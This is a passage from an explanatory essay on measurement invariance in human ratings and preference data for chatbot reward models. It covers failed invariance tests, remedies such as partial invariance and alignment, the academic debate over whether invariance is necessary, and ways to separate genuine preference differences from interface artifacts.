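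Sachdeva and Boudol fix the comments' scores and the items' difficulties at their human values, so they can compare the models' severity directly with people's. The result still depends on which items are included. Their nine models are less severe than the median human across all ten items, but they are relatively strict about dehumanisation, violence and genocide. A questionnaire with only those three items would make the models look more severe, and possibly stricter than people.

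## What to do when a test fails

A failed test shows that some items work differently in two contexts, but not whether the difference matters. With enough data almost every test fails. A workable procedure is:

1. Write down the decision that depends on the data, such as which of two chatbot versions to release.
2. Work out the answer with all the items, without the flagged items, and with the flagged items corrected for their estimated shift.
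3. If the three answers agree, go ahead and report the failure alongside the result.
4. If they disagree, find out why the items failed. Repair the instrument if it caused the failure, and keep the difference if people want different things.
5. If the cause stays unclear, report the range of answers or collect better data.

### Checking whether the failure changes the decision

Suppose the company tests a detailed version of its chatbot on the wide screen and a brief version in the narrow window. A thousand people rate each version from 1 to 7 on four items. In an earlier pilot, people in both interfaces rated the same answers. Three items worked the same way in both, but "easy to read" scored 0.6 points lower in the narrow window among people who gave the same ratings on the other items. This difference was highly statistically significant, so the test failed.

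Here are two sets of results the company might get:

| Item | First case, detailed | First case, brief | Second case, detailed | Second case, brief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 5.6 | 5.0 | 5.2 | 5.3 |
| Useful | 5.5 | 5.0 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| Clear | 5.3 | 4.9 | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| Easy to read | 5.4 | 4.3 | 5.4 | 4.5 |

The detailed version's lead depends on how the analyst treats the last item:

| Treatment of "easy to read" | Lead in first case | Lead in second case |
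|---|---|---|
| Keep it | 0.65 | 0.13 |
| Drop it | 0.50 | −0.13 |
| Add 0.6 to the narrow-window rating | 0.50 | −0.03 |

If people's average ratings have a standard deviation of 1, each lead has a margin of error of about 0.09. In the first case, the detailed version wins whether the analyst keeps, drops or corrects the item. In the second, it wins if the analyst keeps the item, loses if the analyst drops it, and ties if the analyst corrects it. Dropping and correcting give different results because the detailed version is still easier to read after the correction (5.4 against 5.1), and dropping the item leaves out that advantage.

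The company could have avoided the problem by testing both versions in both interfaces. The narrow window would then have lowered both versions' readability ratings by the same 0.6. This design works for a shifted intercept, but a changed loading would affect the two versions differently if they differ in quality.

The analyst can retrain the reward model without the flagged pairs and count how often it picks a different response from the same candidates. Removing any pairs will change some picks, so the analyst also needs to retrain with the same number of random pairs removed instead. If 8% of picks change without the flagged pairs and 7% change without the random ones, the flagged pairs hardly matter.

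### Remedies and what they assume

| Remedy | What it assumes | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the question | The wording or layout caused the failure | People disagree about values, and the new instructions tell them which answer to give |
| Drop the items | The other items cover everything of interest | The dropped item measured something the others miss |
| Free some parameters (partial invariance) | Most items work alike, and the analyst can tell which | The context shifts most of the items |
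| Alignment | Most shifts are tiny and a few are large | Many items shift moderately in the same direction |
| Bayesian approximate invariance | Shifts are small and balance out around zero | One or two items shift a lot |
| Model the context | The system should reproduce the context's effect | The effect is an artifact |
| Keep separate models | Each model has enough data, and its data reflect what people want | Groups are small, new kinds of people arrive, or the groups differ only through an artifact |

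The natural remedy for a confusing question is to rewrite it. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) recommends rewriting when annotators disagree because of unclear guidelines or mistakes, but recommends recording the disagreement when a task draws on their beliefs and experiences. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) adds a third source of disagreement, ambiguity in the text. Guidelines can hide disagreement from any of these sources. For example, if a company tells annotators to prefer the more cautious answer, they will agree more, but the company will learn less about how much caution the annotators want.

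#### Partial and approximate invariance

A partial invariance model lets the parameters of items that seem to differ vary across groups and uses the remaining items as anchors. *Why full, partial, or approximate measurement invariance are not a prerequisite* (Robitzsch and Lüdtke, 2023) objects to this approach when there are more than two groups, because different comparisons can then rely on different items. For example, if one item works differently only in Germany and another only in Austria, comparing Poland with Germany relies on a different set of items from comparing Poland with Austria.

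Alignment automates a similar idea. It first fits a model to each context separately, then looks for latent averages that leave most items with almost no shift and a few with large ones. Its inventors, Asparouhov and Muthén, first suggested that comparisons are usually safe if no more than 20% of the parameters differ, and later allowed more. Bayesian approximate invariance instead gives every item a small shift drawn from a bell curve around zero, so no item counts as an outlier.

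The choice can change the answer a lot. In the earlier example about caution, one item's average rating rose much more than the other two. A method that assumes a few outliers treats that item as an outlier and estimates that people value caution 0.25 more in the narrow window. A method that assumes the shifts balance out estimates about 0.5. Robitzsch and Lüdtke argue that with so few items, the data cannot determine which pattern of shifts is right. They consider it equally defensible to fit a model with equal parameters, knowing it is false, and let every item count the same.

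Whoever writes a simulation decides how the shifts are distributed, so simulations don't settle the matter. Most use a few large shifts, which suits partial invariance and alignment. Robitzsch and Lüdtke report that in their experience with long cognitive tests, the distribution of shifts looks more like a bell curve.

#### Modelling the cause

An analyst who knows what caused the failure can include that cause in the model. For example, if invariance fails only because some people tend to agree with any statement, *Does Acquiescence Disagree with Measurement Invariance Testing?* (2023) advises modelling that tendency and keeping the questionnaire.

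Statements worded in opposite directions can help separate a change in preference from a change in the tendency to agree. Suppose agreement with "I want more warnings" rises by 0.5 points in one context, and agreement with "Warnings are a nuisance" rises by 0.3. A stronger wish for warnings should raise the first and lower the second. If the wish affects both statements equally strongly, and so does the tendency to agree, then the tendency raised both by (0.5 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.4 points, while the wish raised the first and lowered the second by (0.5 − 0.3) / 2 = 0.1.

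If context really changes people's preferences, the reward model can include that effect. In *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025), the importance of keeping a robot away from a stove depends on whether the stove is on. People differed in how the stove's state affected their preferences. With the stove off, one person still wanted the robot to avoid the space directly above it, while another treated all positions alike. Twelve participants described their preferences in their own words before answering the system's questions. For the stove, seven gave much the same general description and five gave their own variations.

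Such descriptions are useful because they explain the context's effect. A model that takes the interface as an input would fit the narrow-window choices equally well whether people wanted shorter answers or couldn't see the end of the long ones. If the layout caused those choices, the chatbot would learn to give phone users short answers they don't want.

#### Separate models

Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, point out that separate reward models require a fixed list of groups, so developers have to collect more data and retrain when a new kind of person arrives. Sun and colleagues instead train one model to infer a new person's weights from a few examples of their choices. They prove that this model can get the weights wrong even with unlimited examples, and show that adding response times fixes this.

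They conclude that choices alone aren't enough, but the proof covers only a single, simplified layer of a neural network. Under their assumptions, an ordinary Bradley–Terry regression on enough varied choices would recover the person's weights. Response times may still help when there are few choices to learn from.

### When filtering removes a minority view

Developers often remove annotators who disagree with the majority. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) warns that this can silence minorities, since a project can raise its agreement score by removing people with different views.

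Suppose 80 of 100 annotators share one standard of rudeness and 20 share another, and the two standards give opposite labels to half of the comments. A careful annotator in the minority then matches the majority label 50% of the time, and so does someone who picks one of the two labels at random. Filtering annotators by how often they match the majority can't separate the two, even though careful minority annotators always match one another and the random annotator matches anyone only half the time.

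*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) uses this difference. Its model gives each comment a separate correct label for each group of annotators. It assumes that each annotator either gives their group's label or, with a probability that varies by person, ignores the comment and answers out of habit. It estimates the labels and each annotator's reliability together.

In a simulation with 150 annotators, a fifth of them in the minority, and five labels per comment, the model's estimates of annotators' reliability had a correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for a similar model that assumes one correct label for everyone. The simulated data followed the model's assumptions, so the test favoured it.

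Recovering a small group's view takes a lot of data. When the minority made up 30% of annotators, five labels per comment were enough to recover its view 92% of the time. At 10%, matching that accuracy would have taken more than 15 labels per comment, because with fewer labels, many comments would be labeled by few or no members of the minority. It's cheaper to recruit more people from the small group than to collect more labels from everyone.

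On real politeness ratings, classifiers trained on the model's labels predicted new annotators' ratings better than classifiers trained on majority votes or on every individual rating. On offensiveness ratings, the difference was not significant. Ivey and colleagues suggest that views of what is offensive didn't differ by the demographic categories they used.

The main risk of relying on demographic groups to protect a minority view is that a filter can remove the same share of every group and still remove mostly people who hold that view. Ghafouri and colleagues found that annotators' demographics, ideology and psychological traits explained little of their inconsistency in rating harm. But the inconsistent annotators gave milder ratings, so a filter based on inconsistency would mostly remove people who see less harm.

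Before filtering, a developer can check whether the people it plans to remove agree with one another more than chance would predict. If they do, some of them probably share a view. They could also have misunderstood the instructions in the same way, so it is worth asking them.

### Is invariance necessary?

Leitgöb and colleagues write that invariance "simply guarantees that the measures at hand can be compared." Most methodological papers treat invariance as a requirement for comparing averages, but a group of critics has disputed this since 2021.

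#### The arithmetic of closed scales

Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023), in *Non-invariance?*, argue that many failures come from the arithmetic of rating scales and not from how people understand the questions. On a scale with fixed ends, the variance of the ratings can't exceed

(average − lowest rating) × (highest rating − average)

When a group's average rating is near the top of the scale, its ratings can't vary as much, so answers to different questions can't vary together as much either. On a scale from 1 to 7, the variance can be as high as 9 when the average is 4, but only 2.75 when the average is 6.5. Loadings can therefore differ between two groups just because one group's average is higher. Welzel and colleagues conclude that a failed test doesn't show that the groups understood the questions differently. They add that failures have little practical consequence, because their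 index of emancipative values, which measures support for personal freedom and equality, still relates to other variables as theory predicts.

Welzel and colleagues treat their index as a sum of separate parts that needn't correlate, the way beer and wine add up to someone's alcohol consumption. In *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2022) reply that this view of values lacks a sufficient theoretical argument. They also point out that existing models for ordered categories can handle averages near the end of a scale. Finally, they argue that checking whether an index relates to other variables as expected already assumes that the index is comparable across groups.

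An analyst can check the second reply by replacing the straight-line model with one that has thresholds between ratings. If the failure disappears, the ends of the scale were probably responsible, and if it persists, they are a less likely explanation. The check is weak when almost everyone gives the top rating, because the data then provide little information about the other thresholds.

Other work supports the third reply. *Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias* (Fischer, Karl and colleagues, 2023) shows with simulations and survey data that results can fit theory and still be biased, and a simulation in the supplement to *The Index of Emancipative Values* illustrates how bias can strengthen correlations between countries. For example, suppose two attitudes are unrelated across countries, each with a variance of 1, and people in some countries agree more readily with everything.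 If this adds a shared component with a variance of 1 to both measures, their correlation rises from 0 to 0.5. A researcher who expected the attitudes to be correlated would take this as confirmation.

In their rejoinder, *Against the Mainstream* (2023), Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert repeat that failures can be arithmetic artifacts and that predictive power matters more. They are right that a failed test doesn't establish a difference in understanding, but that doesn't show that the difference it detected is harmless.

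#### Neither necessary nor sufficient

Robitzsch and Lüdtke go further and argue that meaningful comparisons don't require invariance. They say a researcher can compare two groups' averages even if the gap varies from item to item, just as a medical trial can report a drug's average effect even if the drug helps some patients more than others. They also think an item that behaves differently may reflect a real part of what the questionnaire is meant to measure, so removing it could make the comparison less valid. The readability item in the second case shows how this could happen. Robitzsch and Lüdtke want researchers to give a substantive reason for removing an item, and they still expect translated questions to mean the same thing.

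Raykov, cited in Bratt (2025), argues that invariance isn't sufficient either, because the items may measure different things in each group even when every test passes. For instance, ratings of accuracy and usefulness might have identical loadings and intercepts in two interfaces, but reflect an answer's quality in one and trust in the company's brand in the other.

#### Evidence from half a million survey respondents

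Bratt (2025), in *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach*, examined how much failures matter in practice, using 546,954 responses from 39 countries in 11 rounds of the European Social Survey between 2002 and 2024. Three questions measured trust in other people and three trust in political institutions, all on a scale from 0 to 10. Scalar invariance failed across countries. Bratt then compared each country's simple average with its score from alignment, which allows for differences between items.

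| Comparison | Correlation between simple averages and alignment scores |
|---|---|
| Countries in the same round, social trust | 0.994 to 0.999 |
| Countries in the same round, political trust | 0.983 to 0.998 |
| Political trust over time, most countries | Above 0.98 |
| Political trust over time, United Kingdom | 0.904 |
| Political trust over time, Belgium | 0.786 |

The failures made almost no difference to comparisons between countries. Even a single question did nearly as well, with correlations of about 0.96 or higher. But the confidence intervals for the simple averages were too narrow when judged against the alignment scores, and the two methods gave very different results for Belgium. Bratt notes that a very high correlation can occur even when there is a large discrepancy in one or two countries.

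The two methods use the same answers, so an error that affects all the questions would affect both. The survey contains a likely example. During the pandemic, nine of the 31 countries in the tenth round replaced interviewers with questionnaires that people filled in themselves. Reported trust fell in those countries, but not in the ones that kept interviewers, and recovered in the next round, when the interviewers returned.

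The invariance test missed this. Among 23 countries that took part in all of the last three rounds, alignment flagged these shares of parameters:

| | Round 9 | Round 10 | Round 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social trust | 7.6% | 6.9% | 11.4% |
| Political trust | 27.1% | 18.3% | 23.0% |

The tenth round looked more invariant than the rounds before and after it. Bratt suggests that people report more trust when facing an interviewer, which could raise all the answers together. The countries weren't randomly assigned to a method, so other differences between them could have contributed, but the recovery makes a temporary loss of trust in just those nine countries less plausible.

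Bratt considers simple averages good enough for describing large groups, as long as someone checks them against a more careful method, but not for analysing individuals.

### Which arguments apply to training data

The argument about closed scales applies to ratings of chatbot answers. If most answers are good, ratings will cluster near the top and loadings will shrink. The argument applies less to pairwise choices, because the Bradley–Terry model uses log-odds, which have no upper limit. But pairs on which nearly everyone agrees still provide little information about how much better one answer is.

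Bratt's reassuring correlations are less relevant here because European countries differ so much in trust that small shifts in single questions barely change their order. But the difference in preference between two interfaces may be no larger than the artifact, as in the second invented case.

Training amplifies systematic errors in a reward model. If the model slightly overrates confident language, every increase in confidence earns a higher reward, so training keeps pushing the chatbot in that direction. A failure that doesn't change the ranking of the current answers can therefore still affect the chatbot after training. The analyst should repeat the check on answers from the trained chatbot, not only on the original pairs.

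Robitzsch and Lüdtke's argument depends partly on the questionnaire being fixed. If researchers always use the same five questions, it doesn't matter that using only four of them would have given a different result. But reward models have to score answers that nobody has rated, so a result that depends on the particular pairs in the training data is a serious problem.

Their point about averages applies better here. A company that releases one chatbot for everybody needs some average across contexts. It should weight each context by how often people use the chatbot in it, not by how many choices it collected there. If the contexts are only different ways of asking the same question, averaging across them mixes the artifacts of each.

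The critics' most useful argument is the one from prediction, but only if the prediction is about a different context. A reward model that predicts new choices in the narrow window may just have learned how that window affects people's choices.

### Treating a failure as evidence about causes

*A Causal Framework for the Comparability of Latent Variables* (Sterner, Pargent and colleagues, 2024) cites a review of 918 comparisons of latent averages in two journals. Researchers mentioned invariance for only 4% of the comparisons, and the reviewers couldn't reproduce any of the tests. Sterner and colleagues think researchers skip testing partly because a failed test doesn't show why it failed, which makes testing seem like a hurdle.

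They propose drawing a causal diagram first, with an arrow from each cause to its effect. For a difference between the interfaces on one item, at least three diagrams are possible:

- interface → what people want → answer
- interface → answer
- interface ← age → answer

The first case is a real difference, and the second is an artifact of the interface. In the third, the interface has no effect, but younger people use it more and also respond differently to the item. Leaving an arrow out of a causal diagram is a stronger claim than drawing one, because it assumes the effect is exactly zero.

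Suppose people under 30 rate "easy to read" one point lower than older people who think equally well of the answer. If 80% of people in the narrow window and 20% on the wide screen are under 30, the item will score 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points lower in the narrow window. This gap matches the one in the pilot, but it disappears when the analyst compares people of the same age, and redesigning the window would not close it. To test such explanations, Sterner and colleagues recommend models in which loadings and intercepts can depend on several variables at once.

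Adjusting for the wrong variable can create a gap between contexts. Suppose people have long sessions either because the narrow window slows them down or because the topic interests them. Among people with equally long sessions, those on the wide screen will tend to be more interested, even if the two groups are equally interested overall. An analyst who adjusts for session length might mistake this difference for an effect of the interface.

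*Don't let MI be misunderstood* applies the same approach to change over time, where some failures are expected. After months of using a chatbot, people may have learned to spot invented references, and "accurate" may have come to mean something stricter to them. A fall in their ratings could then reflect better judgment rather than worse answers. Constraining the item's parameters to be equal over time would hide what they had learned.

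Bratt similarly suggests that when data fail badly, researchers can still check whether a relationship holds within each context, even if the averages aren't comparable. The company might not know whether phone users value caution more than desktop users, but it can still find out whether, on each device, people who value caution are more likely to prefer answers with sources.

### Evidence that separates a real difference from an artifact

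Ghafouri and colleagues list four signs of a genuine preference: it is stable over time, survives rewording, predicts what people do, and fits with their related attitudes. A stable artifact can pass the first test, so the other three are more useful here. For the original fall from 70% to 58% in how often people chose the longer answer, the two main explanations make different predictions:

| Evidence | If phone users want less text | If the window hides the end of long answers |
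|---|---|---|
| Interviews | They mention hurry or too much reading | They hadn't noticed that the answer continued |
| Both answers shown in full on a phone | They still choose the shorter one more often | The gap closes |
| A short answer with a button for more | They seldom press it | They press it about as often as people on the wide screen |
| A separate question about hurry | Hurried people account for most of the gap | Hurry makes little difference |

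Interviews are cheap and can reveal explanations nobody had thought of. Before mentioning length, the interviewer should ask what people looked at and how they understood the question. People sometimes invent reasons for their choices, and small samples can miss a common problem. If none of 20 people say they overlooked the end of an answer, up to 14% of users could still be overlooking it.

Predicting later choices is a stronger test, as long as the company collects those choices for the same use but asks for them in a different way. Suppose it collects 1,000 new choices from phone users who see both answers in full. A reward model trained on the old narrow-window choices predicts 66% of them, and one trained on wide-screen choices predicts 72%. If the models disagree on a fifth of the pairs, the six-point gap is about four standard errors. The wide-screen data would then be the better guide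 to what phone users want, even though they came from a different device. The opposite result would suggest that the narrow-window choices reflected something real about phone users' preferences.

The new choices are also made in a particular context, so Meuleman and colleagues' objection applies to them too. Scrolling through two full answers on a phone is tiring and may push people towards the shorter one. The company could add a test that involves no comparison, such as whether people press the button for more text.

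The gap may well have more than one cause. If phone users who see both answers in full choose the longer one 65% of the time, the gap in log-odds between phone and wide screen falls from 0.52 to 0.23. The layout would explain the other 0.30 (the figures are rounded), and the company could train its phone model on the 65% figure, provided the new screen has no artifact of its own.
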